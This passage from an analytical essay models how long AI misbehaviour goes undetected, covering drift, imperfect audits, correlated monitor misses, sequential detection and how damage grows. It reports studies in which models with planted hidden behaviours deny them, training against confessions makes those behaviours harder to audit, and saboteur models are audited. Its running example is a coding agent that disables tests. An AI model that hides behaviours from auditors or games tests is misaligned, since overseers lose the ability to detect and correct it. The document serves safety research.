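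*SafetyDrift* also concludes that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this follows from the design of the chain, and that real agents finish their tasks and stop. Their runs averaged 8.3 steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar chain with two absorbing states, success and failure, so a run can end safely. It treats the results as meaningful only if the chain passes tests of its fit to the recorded runs.

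Damage can be irreversible even if the misbehaviour that caused it does not persist. An agent that leaks customer data in one task may handle the next one properly, though the data stays leaked. So while *SafetyDrift* measures how soon violations begin in a simulated setting, it only makes an assumption about whether they end.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would reduce risk after it rises. It estimates hidden risk levels for a deployed system's data, hardware and models, and changes how the deployed system uses them when the estimates rise. They claim mathematical guarantees on detection delay and containment, under assumptions stated for each result.

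A bound on the expected time to containment usually assumes negative drift, meaning that whenever the risk is too high, regulation lowers it by at least some fixed amount per step on average. The x/δ bound then applies, so a risk 10 units above its limit that falls by 0.5 units per step is back within the limit after about 20 steps. As the assumed drift approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity. Whether a real regulator achieves such a drift is an empirical question, and it could hardly do so for a risk that its estimates miss. In *CENTRY*, the drift comes from continual intervention, so its guarantees do not concern systems that recover by themselves.

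Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, allows for both recovery and escalation. The theory describes the severity x of bias or toxicity in a model's reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from random noise, x changes at the rate

αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ,

where α is the strength with which bias reinforces itself, β is the strength of alignment training and γ is a constant source of new bias. According to Carson, severity corrects itself if β is greater than α and runs away if α is greater than β, with a sharp transition in between.

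With γ = 0, the formula instead makes severity, x, tend towards α/(α + β) for any positive α and β, because x rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above. The level is 1/3 if β is twice α, 1/2 if the two are equal and 2/3 if α is twice β. It rises smoothly as α increases relative to β, with no jump where they are equal.

In this model, if the level towards which severity is pulled lies below the threshold for harm, the pull soon ends harmful episodes. If that level lies above the threshold, severity is normally harmful, and only a run of favourable noise interrupts the harm. Carson did not fit the theory to data, and its waiting-time analysis covers the time until severity becomes harmful rather than the time it takes to fall back below the threshold.

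*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats alignment as something that people must continually maintain, so the direction of drift depends on human effort. With a fixed amount of oversight, a system stays aligned up to a "maintenance frontier", beyond which its alignment decays unless institutions steer it more effectively. The pressure to drift grows with the gap between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to verify. In terms of the random walk, oversight pulls the system towards safety, but the pull reverses once the agents become too capable for that oversight to control. This is economic theory, and the rate of decay has not been measured.

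### Measured drift in conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested whether language models move further from their goals as a conversation gets longer. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's probabilities for the next piece of text and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. In one task, models had to keep to a fixed format for eight turns while a user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with it. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated within a band instead of growing without limit.

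Dongre and colleagues looked for a restoring force by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, as a function of the current divergence. A slope of 0 would indicate a random walk, and a slope between 0 and −1 would indicate a gradual pull towards some level. At −1, each turn would be a fresh draw around a constant average, independent of the previous turn.

The six fitted slopes range from −0.96 to −2.44, and five are below −1. This looks more like noise around a fixed level than a gradual recovery. The steepest slope would make deviations change sign and grow by 44% every turn, which contradicts the stable equilibrium the paper infers. Eight turns also provide only seven changes, and with so few points even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope.

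The experiments are evidence against rapid, unlimited drift over about eight turns, but behaviour can stabilise at a bad level. A judge model gave the simulated customers only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for keeping to their goals. Reminders of the goal raised these scores to 3.3 to 3.4 and lowered the divergence by 6% to 12%. Reminders also lowered the separately estimated equilibrium level for one Llama model, from 20.4 to 17.6, but raised it for a larger one, from 14.8 to 15.7. Divergence from GPT-4.1 does not measure harm, and Dongre and colleagues distinguish this kind of drift from a change in a model's values.

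Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, come closer to measuring return times for unsafe behaviour. They asked 48 master's students to try to make a small language model, Minerva-7B, give unsafe answers, and analysed 597 of the conversations. An automated classifier found unsafe answers in 202 of them, and in 87 of those the model later gave a safe answer. In these 87, unsafe stretches lasted 1.6 turns on average, and the safe stretches that followed lasted 3.7.

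The estimated return time of 1.6 turns is probably too low because it leaves out the 115 conversations in which the model never recovered. Students usually moved on to another task once an attack had worked, so many of these episodes were cut short while the model was still unsafe. Leaving out unfinished episodes biases the estimate towards short ones. Survival analysis can include them by counting each as having lasted at least as long as it was observed.

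The classifier's verdicts on whole conversations agreed with those of human reviewers 77% of the time, and its errors can create false recoveries. If it wrongly labels one answer in a long unsafe stretch as safe, the stretch is counted as two short episodes with a recovery between them. With a larger classifier, which agreed with the reviewers only 70% of the time, the average unsafe stretch was 2.1 turns and only 66 conversations contained a recovery. Some recoveries may also have happened because the student stopped asking for anything unsafe, rather than because the model corrected itself.

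### Returning to the default

Studies of personas, the characters or styles that developers and users ask a model to adopt, give clearer evidence of a pull toward a model's usual behaviour. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed models with a sarcastic or a cold persona over 100 turns. The sarcastic ones became less adversarial, especially those from DeepSeek and OpenAI, and the cold ones became warmer in all three models tested. Both changes were toward each model's usual style, which random drift would not explain. This may be because the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows, a hypothesis that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports in its review of earlier studies.

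The pull is towards the model's default, which may not be what the developer wants. *Model vs. User* (2026) studied models steered towards values they did not favour by default. In one comparison, all four steering methods moved the model towards valuing power over universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) during the first three or four turns. With one method, the model then reversed and favoured universalism again by turn 7. The default was the more reassuring value in this case, but the same pull could undo an instruction meant to make a model safer.

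Models talking to each other also settle into characteristic patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model debated, their answers settled into a style and content typical of that model, and the same happened with different random seeds and with neutral roles. They also cite Anthropic's report of a "spiritual bliss" state, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to symbolic messages. These findings show where conversations tend to go, but measuring a return time would require pushing a model away from its usual style and content, then stopping and counting the turns until it came back.

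The subject of a conversation can affect whether a model keeps its usual assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that, in conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to that persona when the topic was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the topic was emotional problems or the nature of AI. The persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in such sessions and extended its tests to 23 models, though it did not test whether each model would drift in a session it had produced itself. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably remove the drift. A change of persona is not necessarily unsafe.

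Whether returning to its default behaviour makes the coding agent safer depends on what caused the fault. If a misleading document led it to disable tests in one session, returning to its default would end the episode. If training taught it to disable tests, doing so is its default, and an instruction not to disable them loses influence during a long session.

If a conversation leads an agent astray, the effect ends when the agent's task does, unless the agent has saved something to memory. A fault in a deployed model's weights, the numbers set by training, lasts longer because the weights do not change by themselves. It persists until developers retrain, patch or replace the model, or until the situations that trigger it stop arising. For most purposes, such a fault is therefore an absorbing state, and the T/2 of the simplest model applies.

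Agents that keep learning or write to a lasting memory are the most likely to follow a random walk, because each session can shift the starting point of the next. Testing this would require long records, since it can take thousands of steps to distinguish a weak pull towards safety from none, and the persona study covered only 100 turns.

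## Checks that miss and problems that are hard to see

The cap of one interval T on undetected time holds only if checks never miss, and the coding agent's reviewers missed the disabled tests on day 7. Suppose instead that each check reveals an ongoing episode with the same detection probability p, that a miss at one check has no bearing on the next, and that the episode does not end by itself. On average, the first check comes T/2 after onset and detection takes 1/p checks, which adds 1/p − 1 further intervals. The mean undetected time is

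T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If every check catches the problem (p = 1), the average delay before detection is T/2, half the interval between checks. The delay rises to 1.5 intervals at p = 0.5 and 9.5 intervals at p = 0.1, so weekly checks that each have a one-in-ten chance of catching the problem take more than two months on average to find it. Doubling p from 0.1 then helps about as much as checking twice as often, cutting the average delay to 4.5 weeks rather than 4.75. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 saves only about a tenth of an interval.

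Misses also shorten the best interval between checks. With the new mean in the cost calculation, T* becomes √(c/(λd(1/p − 1/2))). In the earlier example of the $2,000 audit, a p of 0.1 cuts the best interval from 17 days to about 4 and raises the total cost from $234 to about $1,020 a day.

When checks can miss, there is no hard cap on how long an episode can go undetected, but very long episodes are still rare. If each check catches the behaviour with probability p, the chance that an episode survives n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a geometric distribution, the discrete counterpart of the exponential. Even with p = 0.1, 35% of episodes survive 10 checks, 0.5% survive 50 and 0.003% survive 100.

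Reliability engineers use this model for safety equipment. *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure*, by Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade, applies it to a valve that should isolate a damaged part of a pipe network. Inspectors shut the valve and measure the leak. A good valve might let through less than 0.1% of the normal flow, a failed one more than 2%, and a defective one an amount in between. The model gives defective and failed valves separate miss probabilities, and inspectors would miss defective valves more often. An agent that disables one test a week is likewise harder to notice than one that disables fifty, so p may rise as an episode gets worse.

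In that model, misses at successive inspections are independent. But Cavalcante and colleagues note that an inspection can probably never reproduce the exact conditions of a real emergency. A flood barrier that rises in a drill may still fail in a flood. If a fault appears only in conditions that the drill leaves out, every drill will miss it for the same reason, so ten clean drills give little more evidence than one that the barrier will work.

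### When detection probability varies between problems

Audits of models with known faults show how much p can vary. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Most versions deny their behaviour when asked. An automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times and made ten guesses at the behaviour each time. With ordinary chat tools, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Real audits may do worse, since this investigator knew there was something to find and needed only one correct guess out of ten.

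If these rates held in repeated independent audits, five audits would miss the animal welfare behaviour about one time in a million and the deference 21% of the time. Using the overall average detection rate of 35.5% for both would give a miss rate of 11% for each.

To see what this variation does to long waits, suppose that p differs from problem to problem and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A problem with a given p survives n checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

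∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

After 10 checks, 1/11 of problems, or about 9%, remain undetected. If every problem had p = 0.5, the same average, about 0.1% would remain. The mean number of checks needed is the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The mean undetected time is therefore infinite, even though the detection time for each problem follows a geometric distribution with a finite mean.

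The general version replaces the even spread with a beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). The number of checks then follows a *beta-geometric* distribution. For large n, the chance that a problem survives n checks falls like n^(−a). The mean number of checks is (a + b − 1)/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The even spread has a = b = 1, so its mean is infinite. With a = b = 2, p still averages 0.5, but few problems have p close to zero, and the mean is three checks.

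Statisticians use this distribution in other fields. *Parameter estimation of beta-geometric model with application to human fecundability data* (2014) applies it to the number of months couples take to conceive, where each couple's monthly chance is constant but some couples have a much higher chance than others. *Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions* (2020) treats the geometric distribution as the special case in which p does not vary, and derives tests for it. A company that knew how many checks had missed each past problem could use such a test to see whether a single value of p fits its record.

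The tail depends on how many problems have a p close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models that make repeated attempts at a problem, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Under mild assumptions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−a) if and only if the density of single-attempt success rates behaves like p^(a−1) near zero. The paper also reports that when Pythia models attempted 128 mathematics problems many times, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all problems followed a power law. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived the same kind of power law from beta-distributed failure rates. The same mathematics applies to repeated checks, but nobody knows whether real alignment problems cluster near zero in the same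 way, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

The table compares four cases in which p averages 0.5. The first check misses half of all problems in every case, so no one can tell from the first round of finds which case applies.

| Detection probability | Survive 1 check | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Mean undetected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every problem | 50% | 0.1% | almost none | 1.5 T |
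| Evenly spread from 0.1 to 0.9 | 50% | 3.6% | 0.00003% | 2.2 T |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | infinite |
| 0 for 5% of problems, 0.53 for the rest | 50% | 5.1% | 5.0% | infinite |

As the second row shows, a minimum value of p above zero restores an exponential tail, but a very low minimum takes a long time to make a difference. If the minimum is 0.01, finding half of the problems with that value takes 69 checks, which is over a year of weekly reviews. With p evenly spread from 0.01 to 1, 1.1% of problems survive 52 weekly checks, compared with 1.9% if there is no minimum.

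The mean changes much more, falling from infinity to 4.2 intervals. If the minimum is a hundred times lower, at 0.0001, the mean is still only 8.7. An infinite mean therefore comes from problems so hard to find that hardly any company would keep records long enough to see their effect. For planning, the share of problems still undetected after a year of checks is more useful.

Repeating a check never finds a problem that the check has no chance of detecting (p = 0). Something close to this happens on multiple-choice tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3%. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys, but the same 37 models would probably still get most of them wrong if asked again.

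### What a clean record is worth

Checks remove the easy problems first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. If p, the chance that a check catches a given problem, is evenly spread from 0 to 1, the average p of problems that have survived n checks is 1/(n + 2). This average, the hazard rate, is 1/2 before any checks and 1/12 after ten misses. It falls only because the easier problems have been removed, not because any individual problem has become harder to find. Halving the number of remaining problems takes about as many further checks as the company has already done.

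A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a certain kind of problem, and ten audits then find nothing. If each audit had a 50% chance of catching any such problem, the chance that the model has one would now be about 0.01%. If the chance of catching it were instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the figure would be about 1%, and an eleventh audit would have only a one in twelve chance of finding the problem if it exists.

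The same mistake makes developers underestimate how many problems are left. Say a model has 100 problems, again with p evenly spread, and developers fix each one they find. The first check finds 50 and the second about 17. Developers who assume a constant p will conclude that each check finds two thirds of the remaining problems, that there were 75 in total and that about 8 are left, but about 33 are left. Bird counts can be too low for a similar reason. According to *Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions* (2016), observers often detect more birds in the first few minutes than a constant detection rate would predict, and a model that ignores differences between birds underestimates the population.

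A company could estimate its own p better by running the same audit many times on models with planted faults and fitting a distribution to the success rates, taking into account how many faults no run finds. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution in this way to predict success rates after many attempts. On synthetic data, their method estimated the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the average curve. The company's estimate would still rely on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones.

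Audit results vary widely with what researchers planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure on models they had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging for overt sabotage, but three detections in three trials are still compatible with a detection probability as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

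### Misses with a common cause

Variation in p also means that misses are correlated. If p is evenly spread and we know only that the first check missed, the chance that the second one misses too is 2/3 rather than 1/2. After ten misses, the chance of an eleventh is 11/12. A statistician who saw only the results, without knowing that p varied, would calculate a correlation of 1/3 between the misses at any two checks. (This concerns repeated misses within one episode. Dependence between episodes is a matter for the next section but one.)

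Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency for AI agents can be used in the same way. It distinguishes an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same overall rate. The measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. For an audit that finds half of all planted problems, the measure is 0 if every problem has a 50% chance of being found and 1 if the audit always finds the same half. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the measure is 1/3, the same as the correlation.

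Using several different models as monitors should help, provided they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that they often make the same ones. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. If this trend holds for monitoring, replacing weak monitors with strong ones will raise p but make the remaining misses more alike.

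The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it cannot be used as the correlation between misses. In a more relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to invite the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had decided independently, 0.3% of applicants would have received no invitation. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject, but the gap still suggests that additional opinions can add little if they rest on similar judgments.

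Models are also unreliable judges of systems that share their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger for models from the same company or family. A reviewer model built on the same base as the coding agent could accept a bad reason for disabling a test.

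How a company combines its monitors also affects which problems it catches. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A test-taker can't use that result without knowing which model to believe, but a company can have a person review every case that any monitor flags. This would catch many problems that a majority vote would miss, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently flags 2% of clean cases, people have to review 26% of clean cases.

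Adding a different kind of check can catch more than repeating the same one. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that probes a model in long conversations, its overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. However, it found the deference in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, and the animal welfare behaviour in 37 instead of 60. If runs are independent for a given behaviour, two ordinary audits would both miss the deference 54% of the time. Replacing one of them with a Petri audit would lower that to 26%, but would raise the miss rate for the animal welfare behaviour from 0.4% to 2.6%.

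Holding more conversations does not always uncover more problems. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. If each conversation had even an independent 1% chance of exposing a given behaviour, 300 of them would miss it only 5% of the time. Either the other three behaviours were much harder to trigger, or they appeared and the agent failed to recognise them. Sheshadri and colleagues saw their own investigator fail to recognise evidence in this way. It sometimes had the evidence from a tool but could not separate it from noise or form the right hypothesis from it.

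### Combining weak evidence over time

The calculations so far treat each check separately and discard the evidence from checks that fail. A monitor that combines evidence across checks can do better, because observations that are inconclusive on their own may be convincing together. Suppose an automated scan flags 10% of the coding agent's sessions when the agent behaves properly and 30% when it is disabling tests. One flag is weak evidence of misbehaviour, but a 30% flag rate over a long run of sessions would be hard to explain if the agent were behaving properly.

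*Sequential detection* turns this into a rule. The standard method, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), dates from E. S. Page's work in 1954. It keeps a score that starts at zero. After each session it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the session's result if the agent is unsafe divided by its probability if the agent is safe. A flagged session adds ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10, and an unflagged one adds ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long safe period does not build up a negative score that would delay the alarm for a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

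While the agent is safe, the score tends to fall. Once it is unsafe, the score rises by an average of D per session, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsafe and safe results, the same measure that Dongre and colleagues used for drift in conversations. Here D = 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.15. The score therefore takes roughly h/D sessions to reach the threshold. A general result of sequential analysis is that false alarms are at least e^h sessions apart on average. To keep them at least γ sessions apart, one can set h = ln γ, which gives

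mean delay ≈ ln(γ)/D.

For γ = 1,000 the delay is about 45 sessions, so an agent that runs 20 sessions a day would be caught in just over two days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 15 sessions, because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ. The best argument for frequent automated checks is that each one can be poor, as long as there are many and they provide some independent information.

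However, pooling works only if the problem changes the flag rate. If the unsafe agent's sessions were flagged 12% of the time instead of 30%, D would be about 0.002 and the delay about 3,300 sessions. If the rate did not change at all, the alarm would go off only by chance. For small changes in the flag rate, the delay grows with the inverse square of the change, so halving the change quadruples the delay. Pooling can therefore detect many problems that single checks would miss, but if some problems change the flag rate by amounts arbitrarily close to zero, the distribution of delays still has a heavy tail.

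A monitor that pools evidence also needs a baseline to compare with. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses a probabilistic model of the system as the baseline. In that paper, "alignment" means that the model predicts the system well, which has nothing to do with the system's values. Before each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next states. After the step, the monitor scores the prediction against what happened and calculates a range for the true average score so far. These ranges form a *confidence sequence*, which means that with high probability, say 95%, every range contains the true average for its step. Ordinary 95% intervals don't give this guarantee when someone checks them after each step and stops at the first alarming result.

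In one set of tests, a monitor had to decide which of two models better predicted a simulated system. It needed 29 to 78 observations on average when one model was badly wrong. When one model had only some added noise, the monitor usually needed 63 to 562, and in four of 32 comparisons it had not decided after 1,000.

A company could apply this method to a model of how its coding agent normally behaves. It would detect a change, but it would miss an agent that had been unsafe from the start, because the baseline would also be unsafe. The monitor's score also averages over the whole history, so a late change takes time to show. For example, 100 bad predictions after 1,000 good ones make up only 9% of the average. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its score go below zero. Henzinger and colleagues also describe a version that gives more weight to important transitions, such as leaving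 a group of states that should be safe. In a small example, it detected a dangerous mismatch earlier than the unweighted monitor, even though its ranges narrowed more slowly.

A monitor's memory must also suit the pace of its observations. The monitor with the 150-second half-life, described earlier, went from constant alarm to silence as the gaps between actions grew. Modgil explains that the score can reach its threshold only if each action adds more than fades before the next. In the replays, the average action added between 0.015 and 0.036, and the score had to climb 0.6 above its baseline, so the change should come at gaps of roughly 6 to 13 seconds. All 20 sessions changed somewhere between 1 and 30 seconds, but the predictions for individual sessions were right for only 8 of the 20.

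A trigger that responded only when the score first crossed the threshold avoided the constant alarm, raising at most three alarms per session. The pace did not affect the simpler monitor in the same experiment, a CUSUM. In a corrected version of the paper, Modgil limits the constant-alarm result to the pace, model and session lengths tested. A companion study of a slower production agent found that the score never reached its ceiling in shorter sessions. The lesson for weekly reviews is to carry evidence from one review to the next, for instance in a file of unresolved suspicions.

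### What correction leaves behind

Repeated correction may remove the problems that developers can detect and leave the rest, so a model can become less aligned while it continues to pass its tests. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call this the *alignment drift hypothesis*, though they have doubts about it. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment declined roughly logarithmically, but experiments with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) gave mixed results.

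The mixture of detection probabilities described above can produce a logarithmic decline even if the model does not act strategically. Suppose one new problem appears in each interval, its p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and developers immediately fix whatever a check finds. A problem that has been through k checks remains undetected with probability 1/(k + 1). Summing this probability over all the problems gives an average of 2.0 undetected problems after 10 checks, 4.2 after 100 and 6.5 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of checks adds about 2.3 problems.

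This would be hard to see in the company's records. The tenth check finds 0.91 problems on average and the hundredth finds 0.99, so in both periods developers fix nearly as many problems as appear. Meanwhile, the average p of the remaining problems falls from 21% to 12%. If every problem had p = 0.5, the number remaining would level off at one. If 5% of new problems had p = 0, the number would eventually rise by one every 20 intervals, much faster than logarithmic growth in the long run. The hypothesis therefore depends on where new problems come from and how hard they are to see, neither of which anyone has measured for a deployed model.

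AuditBench provides some related evidence on training against the visible signs of a problem. Before the audits, Sheshadri and colleagues collected conversations in which their models had admitted the hidden behaviour, rewrote the answers to remove the admissions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed far less often but still showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. The behaviours were harder to find when the training method also directly penalised confessions than when it only rewarded the rewritten answers.

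Auditing success also depended on how the behaviour had been planted. The best auditing tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The improvement was much smaller for models that had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared if those models had also received the stronger training against confession.

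This does not show that ordinary correction hides problems. The researchers wanted to keep the behaviour, and they included examples of it in the same training that suppressed the confessions. A developer who finds that an agent has disabled tests would train it not to. If that training changes how the agent handles failing tests in general, it may also remove related habits that no check has found, such as writing tests that cannot fail. If it teaches the agent only to avoid the pattern that reviewers look for, those habits will stay. Researchers could test which happens by planting two related behaviours in a model, correcting only one, and measuring how strongly the other remains and how often an audit finds it.

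## How undetected time turns into damage

Undetected time matters mainly because of the damage done during it, but the damage need not be proportional to the time. If the coding agent disables one test a day, an episode that lasts twice as long does roughly twice the damage. If other agents copy the habit, doubling the length of the episode may multiply the damage many times. With this kind of growth, damage can have a heavy tail even when undetected time does not.

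### Growth over a random time

Suppose damage starts at 1 unit and grows at a constant rate g, so that it reaches e^(gt) after t days. Suppose also that undetected time is exponential with hazard rate μ, as it would be with perfect checks at random moments. Damage exceeds h only if the episode goes undetected for more than ln(h)/g days. The chance of this is e^(−μ ln(h)/g), which equals

h^(−μ/g).

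The damage follows a power law with tail exponent μ/g, because longer episodes are exponentially less likely but do exponentially more damage. The mean damage is μ/(μ − g) if g is smaller than μ, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose undetected time averages 30 days. If damage doubles every 30 days, the exponent is 1.44 and the mean damage is 3.3 units, but if it doubles every 15 days, the exponent is 0.72 and the mean is infinite. The mean is infinite whenever the doubling time is 30 × ln 2 (about 21) days or less. The difference is hard to see in a typical episode, since the median damage is 1.6 units in the slower case and 2.6 in the faster one. But the chance of damage exceeding 1,000 units is 0.005% in the slower case and 0.7% in the faster one.

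*Thresholded Power Law Size Distributions of Instabilities in Astrophysics* (2015) traces this mechanism to Willis and Yule's 1922 work on the geographical distribution of plants and animals. The mechanism depends on the stopping time being random. According to *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017), a standard model of random growth gives a lognormal distribution at any fixed time, whose tail falls faster than a power law.

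Beare and Toda (2020), in *On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19*, tested the mechanism on confirmed cases in 2,121 US counties at the end of March 2020. Cases grew by about 18% a day, regardless of how many a county already had. Beare and Toda calculated a tail exponent of 0.936 from the spread of growth rates and outbreak ages, close to the 0.930 (standard error 0.081) estimated directly from the case counts. They measured each outbreak's age from the county's first case to a fixed date, so the test supports the mathematics but doesn't show that AI incidents follow it.

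Regular checks that sometimes miss problems produce the same kind of tail. If damage grows by a factor G between checks, and each check finds the problem with probability p, a formula in Beare and Toda implies that the mean damage is finite only if (1 − p)G is less than 1. For the mean to be finite at p = 0.5, damage must grow by a factor of less than 2 between checks. With weekly checks and p = 0.1, it must take more than 46 days to double. If p varies between problems and can be arbitrarily close to zero, the mean is infinite however slowly damage grows.

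If G varies, the condition uses its arithmetic mean, which bursts of growth push up. Suppose damage stays the same in half of the intervals and triples in the other half. Over a long episode, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 per interval, which looks safe at p = 0.5. But the arithmetic mean of the growth factors is 2, so the mean damage is infinite.

An infinite mean is a practical problem for anyone who has to set aside money for losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, warns that losses from these agents could become heavy-tailed. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies increases an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than it increases the premiums available to pay for one.

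### Damage that does not compound

The table compares five ways damage can develop. The middle columns are based on exponentially distributed undetected times, and the last column is based on a perfect check every 30 days. In the saturating case, 63% of the damage happens within a day.

| Course of damage | Mean damage, 30 days undetected on average | Mean damage, 15 days undetected on average | Most damage with a perfect check every 30 days |
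|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first minutes | the full amount | the full amount | the full amount |
| Saturating | 97% of the full amount | 94% | almost the full amount |
| Linear | 30 days' worth | 15 days' worth | 30 days' worth |
| Doubling every 30 days | 3.3 units | 1.5 units | 2 units |
| Doubling every 15 days | infinite | 3.3 units | 4 units |

When an agent emails raw customer data to an outsider, most of the harm is done once the message is sent. Hourly reviews do little more than weekly ones to reduce that harm, although they may stop the next leak. To reduce the harm from the first leak, the company has to block the email or make the agent less likely to send it.

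When damage saturates, checking more often helps little until the interval between checks is about as short as the time the damage takes. Suppose 63% of the damage happens within an hour. Checks that never miss the misbehaviour would still let through, on average, 99% of the damage if run weekly, 96% if run daily and 37% if run hourly. A company that moved from weekly to daily reviews would pay for seven times as many reviews but prevent little additional damage.

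### Choosing the interval by growth rate

A perfect check every T caps damage at e^(gT). If damage doubles every 15 days, a check every 30 days limits it to 4 units, with a mean of 2.2. A check every 90 days limits it to 64 units, with a mean of 15. To keep damage below H times its starting size, one needs

T = ln(H)/g.

For a tenfold limit, this is 3.3 doubling times. The cost of a check and the onset rate λ do not appear in the formula, so a problem that seldom arises still needs frequent checks if it grows fast. An error in the growth rate matters far more than an error in any quantity in the earlier formula, T* = √(2c/(λd)), where an onset rate four times as high as expected raised costs by 25%. If the growth rate is twice as high as expected, a problem can grow a hundredfold between checks instead of tenfold.

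The earlier example had a $2,000 audit, one onset a year and damage of $5,000 a day. This gave an audit interval of 17 days, so an episode could cost at most about $85,000. If the daily damage starts at $5,000 but doubles every two days, the same interval allows a loss of $5.4 million. The interval that minimises average cost is then 7 days, which limits the loss to about $150,000.

Even that calculation leads to larger maximum losses when onsets are rarer. With one onset every ten years, the interval with the lowest average cost is 12 days, and the maximum loss rises to about $810,000. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the mean is the wrong summary of a long-tailed loss distribution. A company that accepts this can base its interval on the largest loss it could bear. If that is $50,000, it needs a check every 4.3 days, however rare onsets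 are.

These limits hold only if the checks are perfect. At p = 0.5, weekly checks would give an infinite mean loss in this example, and the company would have to check more often than every two days to make it finite.

### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes another source of heavy-tailed losses. The argument comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump between stable states. It has five premises:

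1. An AI system has a state x, such as its degree of misalignment. It settles at a stable level that depends on a control parameter α, such as computing resources or the intensity of attacks.
2. Below a critical value α_c, x stays near zero and causes no loss. Above it, the safe level disappears or becomes unstable, and x jumps to a distant one.
3. α varies at random and has some chance of exceeding α_c.
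4. The loss increases with the new level of x, for example in proportion to its square.
5. The new level tends to infinity as α approaches α_c from above.

Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is effectively the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the distribution of losses has a tail like a power law.

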